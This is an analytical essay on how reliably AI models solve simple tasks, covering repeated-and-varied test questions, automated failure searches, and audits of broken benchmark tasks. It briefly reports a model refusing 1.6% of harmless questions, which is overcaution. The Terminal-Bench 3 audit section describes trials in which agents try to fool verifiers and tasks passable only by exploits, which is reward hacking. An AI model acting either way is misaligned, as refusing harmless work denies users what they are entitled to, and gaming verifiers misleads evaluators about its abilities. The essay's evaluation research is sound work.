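There also seem to be no published ActiveVision scores for models released since July, and other tests suggest that newer models see better. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra found about 80% of assembly mistakes in photographs of IKEA furniture. The best model in November 2025 found 28%. But GPT-6 Astra got most of HumanSightBench's counting questions wrong. The best current model would probably beat 10.6% on ActiveVision, but these results don't show by how much.

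### How Humanity's First Exam chose its questions

Google's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, can help distinguish inability from occasional slips because it repeats each question and varies it. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that need the same skill but change details such as names, order or layout. One family has four pictures of multicoloured writing, each with a question about the colours of particular letters. About 58% of the prompts include a picture.

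Kelly and colleagues drew up a list of simple skills from social media posts that showed models making elementary mistakes, then wrote new prompts for each skill. Each prompt had to be easy to explain and solvable without expert knowledge, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts. Variants of the prompts had to pass a similar test with seven models.

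This produced 315 complete families. Four people then tried each original prompt without tools. The team dropped 64 families because fewer than three people solved the original prompt. It dropped another 115, more than a third of the total, because an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer.

The filter makes these prompts harder for models than everyday questions, but it biases scores downward less than the filter used for Humanity's Last Exam. A prompt had to make only one model fail once, and 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after the team had finished collecting prompts. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google is seeking more prompts like these through a three-week public contest, with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that frontier models still get wrong.

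### Cannot do, or does not do every time

Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on each model. If c of the six answers are correct, the estimated chance that four attempts all succeed is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Six correct answers give 100%, five give 33%, four give 7%, and three or fewer give zero. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four prompts, so it estimates the chance that 16 attempts, four on each prompt, all succeed. This is a harsh measure. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family gets 33% for that family.

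The five best models were correct on 96% to 98% of single attempts but averaged 85.8% on the family score. The table shows four of the 18 models.

| Model | Single attempt | At least one of four attempts on a prompt | All four attempts on a prompt | All 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
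| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, gets 85.4% of prompts right at least once in four attempts but only 60.9% right all four times. For GPT-6.2 Astra, these two rates differ by only 0.4 points. It fails about 2% of the prompts, and it fails nearly all of those on every attempt. If its mistakes were scattered at random, it would get all 16 attempts right in about 70% of families (0.978^16). It actually does so in 92.4% of families, because its mistakes are concentrated on a few prompts.

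Kelly and colleagues conclude that when frontier models fail elementary tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of ability. Their evidence is that the top models solve nearly every task family at least once. But a family counts as solved after one success in 16 attempts across four prompts, so a model could fail three of the prompts every time and still get full marks. The results for individual prompts are more informative. Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half from prompts it sometimes got right.

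A model that fails a prompt on every attempt may still have the underlying ability. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the four-prompt families with any failure had failures on only one prompt, and the model solved the other three on every attempt. If the model lacked the skill, it would probably fail all four. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed 78 of 108 attempts at that variant, but only 11 attempts at the other three prompts combined. Random errors would not be so concentrated, so some detail of that variant seems to cause failures in models that can otherwise do the task.

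Models commonly have an ability in general but fail on particular inputs every time, which neither "cannot do" nor "does not do every time" describes. Evaluators can detect this only if they both repeat a question and vary it. ActiveVision has five different pictures per task but scores only one attempt at each, so readers can't tell how much of a low score would recur if the models tried again. Where all six models scored zero on all five pictures, occasional slips are an unlikely explanation.

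A few failures are refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of attempts, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%. The team counted them as failures because a model has no good reason to refuse such harmless questions.

### Where the mistakes are

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mainly through misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounting (23%). These are two of the weaknesses that ActiveVision measures. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models that took the exam, classified the causes, but Gemini 4 Carbon chose the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of the wrong answers to visual perception.

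In both tests, extra reasoning also did little for vision. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Across all 18 models, counting objects was the skill that improved least.

People showed the opposite pattern to models. On the original 315 prompts, they were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76%). They did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. How hard a question is for people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for models.

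The claim that people find the whole exam easy is also overstated. On the prompts in the final exam, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, and that figure is inflated because the team had already removed prompts that people often missed. The best models now score above 90.8% on single attempts. Nobody tested whether people could get all 16 attempts right. If their errors were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would do so only about 21% of the time. The real figure may be much higher, since people who understand a question will tend to get it right again. Without that figure, the exam can't show that models are less reliable than people.

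Humanity's First Exam gives a rough idea of progress since ActiveVision. GPT-5.5, the best model on ActiveVision, was correct on 84.5% of single attempts at the exam's questions, compared with 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of the difference comes from the filter, because GPT-5.5 was one of the models whose failures decided which prompts to keep. The choice of task also matters a lot, since GPT-5.5 got most of these simple questions right but nearly 90% of ActiveVision's crowded pictures wrong.

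### SimpleBench and the trouble with small human samples

The gap between people and models has closed on SimpleBench, a test of over 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many with a trick in the wording. Nine people averaged 83.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in an early round of testing. By November 2025 SimpleBench listed Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%, and Claude Fable later reached 81.9%. By 21 November 2026 the organisers had crossed out the site's statement that people outperformed every model.

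Nobody can say exactly when models caught up, because the human average is uncertain. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* notes that the nine people answered only some of the questions. If individual scores typically differed from the average by 10 points, the 95% interval for the human average would run from about 76% to 91%, and Gemini 3 Pro might already have matched that average in 2025. The 42-point gap between people and o1-preview was convincing even with nine people, but the later two-point gap was too small to mean much with so few.

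People and models can have the same average score on a test and make different mistakes. A model that scores 84% fails about one question in six, and those may be questions that nearly everyone gets right. An evaluator would have to compare people and models question by question to know whether they are.

### What the results mean for real use

These scores are a useful guide to which jobs need checking, though they are not error rates for ordinary work. A model is likely to make more mistakes when counting stock in a photograph or tracing a wire through a diagram than when sorting a list.

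Running a model several times and comparing the answers can help a user catch inconsistent failures, but it is less useful for repeatable ones. For GPT-6 Luna, choosing the best of four attempts could raise accuracy on Humanity's First Exam from 74.8% to 85.4%, provided that the user can recognise a correct answer. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the gain would be 0.1 points because the model usually repeats its mistakes, so agreement between its answers is weak evidence that they are right. Switching to another company's model may not help either when most models fail on the same variant.

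Mistakes can also be hard to spot. In 40% of failures on Google's exam, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A count of 47 boxes looks as plausible as the correct 48, so someone has to recount the boxes to catch the error. Asking the model to look again in a separate message may help, as it did in Shi and colleagues' experiment, but that result comes from open models and mostly from mathematical diagrams.

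Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that a model that cannot count, trace or compare reliably in controlled images has no path to reliability in fields such as radiology and industrial inspection. This is too strong, because a hospital or factory can use software trained for one kind of image, and an engineer can often give a model the data behind a diagram instead of a picture of it. The coding agents' results show that tools can make up for some of the weakness, though not reliably. The argument is more convincing for a general-purpose model working alone from a photograph.

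The tests don't measure how these failures affect longer jobs, where small errors can compound. Every item in Humanity's First Exam is a single question that the model answers without tools. During a real task, a model might notice a wrong count when a later step contradicts it, or it might base every later step on the mistake.

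## Automated searches for failures

A test written by hand covers only the weaknesses that its writers thought of. Kelly and colleagues took their list of simple skills from social media posts, and ActiveVision was based on a single idea about how people look at pictures. For *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), students wrote most of the 235 questions to defeat two particular frontier models, and the paper warns that the set may miss other kinds of failure. Some evaluators therefore use one model to write tests for another. A model can propose thousands of tasks cheaply and adjust them based on the tested model's latest results. These searches are good at producing suspected weaknesses, but the published ones provide little evidence about which weaknesses all frontier models share.

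### One model sets tasks for another

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method meant to find "unknown unknowns", the abilities and failures that no test author would think to include. One model acts as the *scientist* and another as the *subject*, though the same model can play both roles.

1. The search keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. In each round the scientist sees a random sample from the archive.
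2. The scientist proposes a new kind of task and writes it as a program, with specific examples, instructions for the subject and a way to score the answer. It checks its own draft for errors and adjusts the difficulty to how easily the subject solves it.
3. A novelty filter finds the most similar tasks in the archive. The scientist compares the proposal with them and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
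4. The subject attempts the task several times. A program grades tasks that have one right answer, and GPT-4o grades the rest. The search records a capability if the subject succeeds consistently and a failure if it fails consistently.
5. At the end, software groups similar tasks, and the scientist writes a report on the subject's strengths, typical mistakes and surprising results.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about $0.10 per task. The search was still finding new tasks at the end, when around 20% of proposals passed the novelty filter. When asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. Yet it solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that Lu and colleagues could not find online. Few test authors would have guessed that a model could solve that puzzle but fail the arithmetic.

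### Why a good grading score can hide missed failures

People recruited online judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid. They also graded GPT-4o's answers, and the automatic grades matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that were accepted. The score was lower on the tasks that people rated "very difficult", where reliable grading matters most in a search for hard tasks.

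The full results are less reassuring than the F1 score:

| | Automatic grade: correct | Automatic grade: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People: correct | 72.2% | 6.4% |
| People: wrong | 17.0% | 4.5% |

The automatic grader's F1 is 2 × 72.2 / (2 × 72.2 + 17.0 + 6.4), or 0.86. But a grader that accepted every answer would score 0.88, because most of the answers were right. People rejected 21.5% of the answers, and the automatic grader caught only about a fifth of those. When it marked an answer wrong, people agreed 41% of the time. Its F1 for finding wrong answers instead of right ones is 0.28.

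The people could also misjudge a hard task, which may explain some of this disagreement. Repeating each task removes some random grading errors, but not mistakes the grader makes every time, so the search probably missed many real failures and recorded some false ones.

### What changes with a different subject or scientist

Lu and colleagues gave the same 1,330 tasks to Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. It did worse than GPT-4o in almost every group, especially on tasks with several steps, though the gap was narrower in creative writing. Finding failures that models share requires testing them on the same tasks, but this comparison covers whole groups of tasks, so it doesn't identify the individual tasks that both models failed.

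Another search, with GPT-4o as the scientist and Llama as the subject, produced 1,395 tasks. Llama failed to rotate a three-by-three grid of numbers, and on one logic puzzle it repeated the same sentence until it ran out of space.

Changing the scientist had a larger effect. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new ones in 46 groups. They covered most of the same subjects but added many unusual ones, such as biology inspired by quantum physics and the design of invented languages. One task was to make a cipher from the names of colours, but GPT-4o used the names of animals.

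The subject was GPT-4o both times, so the difference came from the scientist model. Automated search doesn't remove the problem of limited imagination, because the scientist model has its own habits and gaps. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models and adding the method to existing tests rather than replacing them.

### Choosing what to test next

Testing one capability properly can take about a hundred tasks, so a search that proposes thousands of capabilities can require hundreds of thousands of tasks. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) tried to reduce this number with a method called Active learning for Capability Evaluation. It tests a few capabilities, predicts the scores on the others, and uses the uncertainty of those predictions to decide what to test next.

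The scientist model, OpenAI's o4-mini, divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, then wrote 8,529 tasks with solutions. Another program turned each capability's description into a list of 512 numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers. The team then reduced each list to a point on a two-dimensional map, where related topics, such as two kinds of geometry, tend to be close together.

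The method assumes that a model's score changes smoothly across this map. It represents the scores with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every point. In a common version, the correlation between the scores of two capabilities a distance d apart is

exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how far similarity extends. If an evaluator measures one capability exactly, the share of the original variance that remains at distance d is

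1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²).

The test removes 37% of the variance at a distance of ℓ but only 2% at twice that distance, where the evaluator learns almost nothing from it.

Afkanpour and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which capability to test next. The first picks the capability with the most uncertain score. The second picks the one whose result should most reduce uncertainty about the others, which favours capabilities with many close neighbours. They applied each rule to half of the 78 capabilities and checked the predictions on the other half. For o3-mini, the two rules reduced prediction errors at a similar rate, but the second reduced uncertainty faster.

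The method produces an estimated *capability profile*, which gives a model's level on each of several capabilities. Neither rule specifically targets failures, although an evaluator could substitute one that favours low predicted scores. The larger problem is that the method assumes capability varies smoothly, so it is likely to miss a narrow failure surrounded by strengths unless someone tests that exact point.

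Stirling numbers of the second kind may be an example in the team's own scores. They count the ways to divide a set of objects into a given number of groups. For four objects and two groups, the answer is seven. Five models from four developers scored between 1% and 17% on this topic. Llama 3.1 70B scored 1%, though it scored 79% on recurrence relations, a related topic.

This apparent shared failure may come from a fault in the test. Small Stirling numbers take only a short calculation, and o3-mini, which scored 17% on them, scored above 90% on several more advanced topics. All five models also scored 100% on four kinds of logic task, including proof by contradiction, which suggests some of the grading was too lenient. People checked 180 tasks from 12 capabilities, but Stirling numbers were not among them. Someone would have to read the questions and answers to tell whether the models or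 the test had failed.

### Training a model to ask harder questions

The scientist models in these two studies followed instructions but did not learn from experience. Jain and colleagues trained the model that asks the questions, using *reinforcement learning*, which makes a behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. Jain and colleagues gave three models separate roles:

- The *questioner* sees a photograph and writes questions about it. It is the only one of the three that learns.
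- The *answerer* is the model under test. It sees the photograph and tries to answer.
- The *verifier* decides whether each question is valid and whether the answer is correct. A valid question must be grammatical, stand alone, depend on the photograph and have one clear answer.

The questioner earns a reward for a valid question that the answerer gets wrong, and a larger one if the question is unlike earlier ones. It earns nothing for a valid question that the answerer gets right, and an invalid question costs it a penalty. In symbols, the reward is

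R = a(D₁ + D₂) × V × (1 − C) − b(1 − V).

V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a and b are fixed weights. D₁ measures how far the question's meaning is from that of the closest earlier question the answerer got wrong about the same photograph. D₂ measures how unusual the question's wording is. If n earlier questions began with the same two words, D₂ = 1/(1 + n), so D₂ is 1 for a question with a new opening and 0.01 for the hundredth question that begins "How many".

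The team removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. These runs used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, as both the questioner and the answerer, with 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes picked at random from a much larger public collection.

| Diversity terms in the reward | Valid questions answered wrongly | Variety of wording | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 0.16 | 108 |
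| Meaning only | 56.5% | 0.19 | 118 |
| Meaning and wording | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |

Without the diversity terms, every question that the answerer gets wrong earns the same reward. The best strategy is then to keep asking one kind of question that usually works, such as "How many...". That raises the failure rate but reveals less about the answerer. With both terms, the questioner moved on to new subjects once the easy ones earned less reward. Its questions also became longer and less direct. Late in training, it might describe an object by its surface texture instead of naming it.

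The failure rate depends heavily on the questioner. With the same answerer, an untrained questioner got wrong answers to only 32% of its valid questions.

### How universal are the "universally hard" skills?

Jain and colleagues used other models to label the skills that each question required. They then ranked the skills by the lowest failure rate of any answerer. Some of the results for the smaller of their two questioners were:

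| Skill | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Lowest failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising signs | 57.5% | 49.2% | 49.9% | 49.2% |
| Recognising logos | 56.6% | 48.6% | 49.3% | 48.6% |
| Recognising traffic signs | 59.6% | 48.6% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Recognising parts of a screen interface | 56.6% | 60.9% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Spotting small differences | 58.2% | 44.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |

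Signs and logos were at the top of the list, with failure rates near 49% even for the best model. The 8-billion-parameter model could usually spot small differences, which the two smaller models often missed. Choosing the largest of the three models could therefore solve the problem with small differences, but not the problem with signs and logos.

Jain and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that greater size alone does not fix the skills at the top. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter models belong to the same generation, so comparing them does isolate size, and the larger model's failure rate on signs was only about eight percentage points lower. But Qwen3-VL-8B is from a newer generation and only slightly larger than the 7-billion-parameter model, so its large gains on small differences probably come more from better training than from size. All three models are also small and from one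 family, so they may share weaknesses that other developers' models lack.

The ranking also depends on which model writes the questions. When the team replaced the 3-billion-parameter questioner with the 7-billion one, Qwen3-VL-8B's failure rate on screen interfaces rose from 23.5% to 50.0%, which moved the skill into the universally hard group. Qwen3-VL-8B's overall failure rate rose from 29% to 39%. So a skill may look easy only because the questioner was too weak to test it properly.

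The team also trained a questioner against each of the three answerers, so each model faced different questions, adapted to its own weaknesses. The results can therefore show that all three models often fail at reading signs, but not that they all misread any particular sign. Questions also required more than three skills on average. One asked which traffic light was immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A model could recognise the stop sign and still get the directions wrong, so the failure rate for a skill includes mistakes unrelated to that skill.

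The team used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to grade the answers for the final failure rates. In a sample of 1,200 answers, its judgments about whether the answerer had failed matched people's 75% of the time. If Gemini and the people each rejected about half of the answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 75% is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement, though Jain and colleagues call it strong. If the same agreement rate applied to signs and all the disagreements went in one direction, the true failure rate behind the reported 49% could be from 24% to 74%. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller, but it is still large enough to make the order of skills with similar scores unreliable.

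The ranking is best read as a list of suspects, with signs and logos the first to test on stronger models.

### What a search across frontier models would need

Nothing in the method restricts it to small models. The questioner learns only from the answers it receives, so an evaluator could run the search on a closed model through its paid interface. Other searches have already covered a wider range of models. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, searched for failures in 12 models from many developers, at a cost of less than $0.10 per test question. Their search alternates between new topics and small variations on questions it has already tried. To choose which earlier question to build on, it scores each one as

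p + β√(ln N / n),

where p is the share of follow-up questions that the model failed, n is the number of follow-ups so far, N is the number of follow-ups tried at the level above, and β sets the value of exploring. The first term favours topics that have produced failures, and the second favours topics that the search has neglected.

In searches that started from a general-knowledge exam, the 12 models failed 36% to 86% of the questions. None of the 12 is a frontier model today, and each search again adapted its questions to one model. To find shared failures, an evaluator would have to pool the questions from all the searches and test every model on all of them, several times and with fresh variants.

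*Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes failures in a form that would make such pooling easier. The researchers searched for combinations of conditions, such as bad weather with a pedestrian nearby, that consistently led a model to make mistakes. In simulated driving, leading vision models overlooked major obstructions and recommended actions that would have caused crashes. An evaluator could build new scenes with the same conditions and test any other model on them.

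The reward would also have to change. *Differences That Matter* (2026) describes a questioner that is rewarded when two models give different answers. This is useful for choosing between models, but a question that both answer wrongly in the same way earns nothing. A search for shared failures needs to reward questions that every model fails. In Jain and colleagues' formula, (1 − C) could be replaced by the product of (1 − C) for every model, which equals 1 only if they all fail. Such rewards would be rare at first. If six models each failed half the questions independently, all six would fail only 1.6% of them. The search might have to start by rewarding questions that most of the models fail and become stricter later.

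A harder problem is where the correct answers come from. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a stronger teacher model searches for a small model's blind spots during development. Frontier models have no clearly stronger teacher. If a frontier model writes the answer key, the search will tend to miss the questions that model can't answer, or will record wrong answers as right. The key has to come from somewhere else. Huang and colleagues let their question writer run programs and search the web to check answers. ActiveVision avoids the problem by having a program draw each picture from a known answer. People could supply the key for tasks they find easy, which would also show that the tasks can be solved.

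Running the tests would cost more than writing the questions. Testing six frontier models on 1,330 tasks, with five attempts per model at each task, would take 39,900 attempts. At $2.74 per attempt, the lowest average cost for a coding agent on ActiveVision, the bill would be about $109,000. Short questions without tools would cost far less, and methods like the one from Afkanpour and colleagues could reduce the number of capabilities to test.

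The search would also need an unusually accurate answer key, because adversarial filtering concentrates faulty questions. Afkanpour and colleagues manually checked the 159 tasks that had passed automatic verification and found only one wrong solution (0.6%). That error rate would hardly affect an average score. But if real failures shared by every frontier model were just as rare, about half of the failures the search found would be mistakes in the test.

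## Checking whether a failure by every model is real

When no model solves a task, the models may lack a capability or the task may be broken. The table of results shows a row of zeros either way. Models can all score zero on something within their ability for at least six reasons:

- The answer key is wrong, so a correct answer earns nothing, as on parts of Humanity's Last Exam.
- The task leaves out information. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 jobs that a model carries out through a computer's command line. One job asked for a faster database query, but the grading program also required the database file to stay identical, byte for byte. The instructions never mentioned this, as Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software*.
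- The environment is broken. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traces five of 23 failures on one web-browsing test to problems such as dead search engines.
- The verifier is bad. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of the official grading programs for 82 tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam. For 27 tasks, the program accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one.
- The harness or its limits don't suit the model. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points lower in one harness than in another until Buchanan and colleagues allowed more time. On ARC-AGI-3, an adapted setup raised one model's score by almost 30 points.
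- The models had too few attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail five times in a row 59% of the time.

Such errors are common even among ordinary failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* checked failures from five tests of models that operate a computer and found that 15.3% had been wrongly scored. In most cases the grader had rejected acceptable work, and in the rest the task was broken. The share should be higher among tasks that no model solves, because faulty tasks tend to end up in that group.

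### The Terminal-Bench 3 audit

Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, measured this share for Terminal-Bench 3, a newer version of the command-line test. Their September audit covers 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials, which cost $105,933 to run. The trials were of four kinds:

| Kind of trial | Number | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempt | 21,219 | Whether an agent can solve the task |
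| Attempt to pass by any available route | 4,668 | Whether an agent can fool the verifier |
| Run of the reference solution | 1,605 | Whether the task author's own solution passes |
| Empty submission | 1,309 | Whether doing nothing fails, as it should |

An *honest pass* is a success on an ordinary attempt. On 125 of the 639 tasks, no agent had one. The team put each of these tasks through a series of checks and gave it the first label that applied:

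1. If the reference solution fails, the task has a broken reference (14 tasks).
2. If faults in the infrastructure running the test caused at least half of the ordinary failures, the task is limited by infrastructure (8 tasks).
3. If there is firm evidence that agents can pass by exploiting the verifier, the task is passable only by an exploit (4 tasks). The evidence must be a saved file that defeats the check when the verifier runs. A suspicious gap in scores is not enough.
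4. If the reference solution has run at least once and passed every time, the task is certified unsolved (78 tasks).
5. Any other task is undecided (21 tasks).

So 47 of the 125 tasks (38%) could not support a claim that the models lacked a capability. The checks identified a fault in 26 of them, and there was not enough evidence to decide about the other 21.

Two tasks show that a score of zero can mean different things. Agents made 33 ordinary attempts at a task called iron-codex and failed every time. The reference solution worked, and infrastructure faults did not cause most of the failures. The median failed attempt produced 275,373 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, so the agents had clearly been able to start work. If a single agent had made all 33 attempts, the failures would put its success rate below about 9%, but if several agents shared the attempts, they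 are weaker evidence about each one. On pipeline-tied-weights, infrastructure faults stopped all 18 attempts before any agent had done substantial work, so that score is not evidence of what the agents can do.

The archive has at least two successful runs of the reference solution for only 25 of the 78 certified tasks. It has a single run for each of the other 53, so they would lose certification if it required two successes. A second run helps catch tasks that work only some of the time. If a task's environment fails at random in half of all runs, one reference run has a 50% chance of missing the problem, and two runs have a 25% chance.

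Some of the labels also rest on the judgment of AI models. On 53 disputed trials, a panel of model judges was unanimous 48 times, but its majority agreed with human labels only 41 times, so unanimity didn't guarantee that the judges were right. However, all 12 labels that the team tried to overturn held up, and moving the 50% threshold for infrastructure faults changed the labels of only one to three tasks.

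The label doesn't show why the agents failed. They may have spent most of their time installing software and never reached the part the author meant to be difficult. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues leave such cases unresolved unless the records show where the attempt went wrong.

A low pass rate also doesn't show whether a task is hard or faulty. The team sorted 555 rejected task proposals by the main reason for rejection. Agents passed 17% of their attempts at the ambiguous tasks and 18% of those at the broken or unpredictable ones. They passed 10% of attempts at tasks that reviewers considered too hard or whose verifier was too closely fitted to one solution. An evaluator who kept the tasks with the lowest scores would have kept many of these rejected tasks.

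The number of tokens needed for a success may be a better guide to how demanding a task is. The team compared 346 tasks that agents had solved at least once. For tasks that agents rarely solved, the successful attempt with the fewest tokens used a median of 24,829, compared with 12,388 for tasks they solved more often. But part of this gap would appear even if the tasks were equally demanding, because a task with many successes has more chances to produce one that uses few tokens.

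### What a perfect selector could solve

A sound task may also go unsolved because too few models tried it or they tried it too few times. In *The Capability Frontier* (June 2026), Fowler, Smith and colleagues estimated how much this matters. They ran 21 models ten times each on the questions in 16 tests on subjects such as programming, medicine and reasoning. They then calculated the score of a perfect selector, an imaginary system that always makes the best choice among the models.

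One version of the selector chooses a model for each question before seeing any answers. It knows every model's true chance of success on that question and picks the highest. Another version asks every model k times and keeps a correct answer if there is one. If the models' chances are p₁, p₂ and so on, and their attempts are independent, this version succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p₁)^k × (1 − p₂)^k × …

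Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and another has a 50% chance. Choosing the better model in advance gives 60%. Asking both models once and keeping any correct answer gives 80%, and asking both twice gives 96%.

The difficulty with choosing in advance is that nobody knows the true chances. Fowler and colleagues had to estimate them from ten attempts, and the model with the best results on a question may just have been lucky. Suppose all 21 models have exactly a 50% chance. The luckiest of them will get about 7.9 out of ten right on average, so a simple calculation would credit the selector with 79% when its true score is 50%. For scores that follow a bell curve, the excess is at most about

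σ√(2 ln L / G),

where L is the number of models, G is the number of attempts and σ is the typical variation between attempts. It grows slowly as the evaluator adds models and shrinks with more attempts.

To correct for this, the team calculated the selector's score using different numbers of attempts and fitted a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

score = α + βG^(−λ).

As G grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so α estimates the score with unlimited attempts. In simulations, this curve needed about 50 attempts to fit well. The team had only ten, so they used a more flexible curve and compared its results with those of a separate statistical model. On average, the correction lowered the selector's score only slightly, from 89.4% to 88.8%. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, it lowered the score much more, from 53.6% to 49.1%.

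| Method | Average score | Average reduction in errors | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each test | 82.4% | – | 40.8% |
| Best model chosen for each question | 88.8% | 54% | 49.0% |
| Correct answer kept, one attempt per model | 91.7% | 66% | 57.4% |
| Correct answer kept, ten attempts per model | 95.2% | 82% | 74.2% |

The 54% and 82% figures make the gains look larger than they are in absolute terms. They are averages of the reductions on 16 tests, so a test with few errors counts as much as a test with many. On one Python test, a rise from 97.4% to 99.5% counts as an 80% reduction. If we use the average scores instead, errors fall from 17.6% to 11.2% (a 36% reduction), or to 4.8% with ten attempts per model (a 73% reduction). The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", is wrong on either calculation, because 82% is a share of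 the errors.

The Terminal-Bench 2.0 results are more useful for judging universal failures. The best model failed about 59% of attempts, but after 210 attempts by 21 models, only about 26% of the tasks remained unsolved. At least one model therefore solved more than half of what looked too hard for the best model. The models tested included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer frontier models, so the unsolved share has probably fallen since.

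More attempts can also hide a real weakness, so they are informative only when a lucky guess is unlikely. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the selector scored 100% with one attempt per model. But with four options per question, 21 random guesses would include the correct answer 99.8% of the time.

Users can't have the perfect selector, because it would require knowing which answers are correct. Choosing a model in advance requires knowing each model's true chance of answering a new question correctly. Choosing among answers afterwards requires a judge that never makes mistakes and costs nothing, as Fowler and colleagues acknowledge. The attempts needed to reach the 82% figure also cost about 55 times as much per question as using the best single model. A user with a strict checker, such as Lean's for proofs, can come close to perfect selection, but most software has only a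 set of tests, and these can be wrong.

### The flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. Its 500 tasks come from real problems in open-source Python software. A model sees a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests then check whether the change works. Three engineers reviewed each task before it entered the set.

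OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many of the remaining failures came from faulty tasks. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't request. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

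Checking that the reference solution passes the tests would not have revealed these flaws. The tests came from the same code change as the reference, so it passes them even when other correct solutions fail. The certified tasks in Terminal-Bench 3 could have the same problem.

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI checked, which were those o3 had trouble with, not the whole test. Still, the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that slowdown may have had more to do with the test than with the models.

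GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from a later release of the software. Neither passing nor failing such a task is good evidence of how well a model can program.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the new test's 731 tasks were also broken. OpenAI's AI-assisted review had found 200 faulty tasks, and a separate review by engineers had found 249.

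The size of the problem depends on what counts as a fault. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). But they removed just 89 of these, and for 223 others they changed only the grading files. Their engineers also left unchanged 43 of the 200 tasks flagged in the final round of audits. The 66% is best read as the share of tasks that needed some maintenance, and OpenAI's 30% as the share with faults serious enough to mislead.

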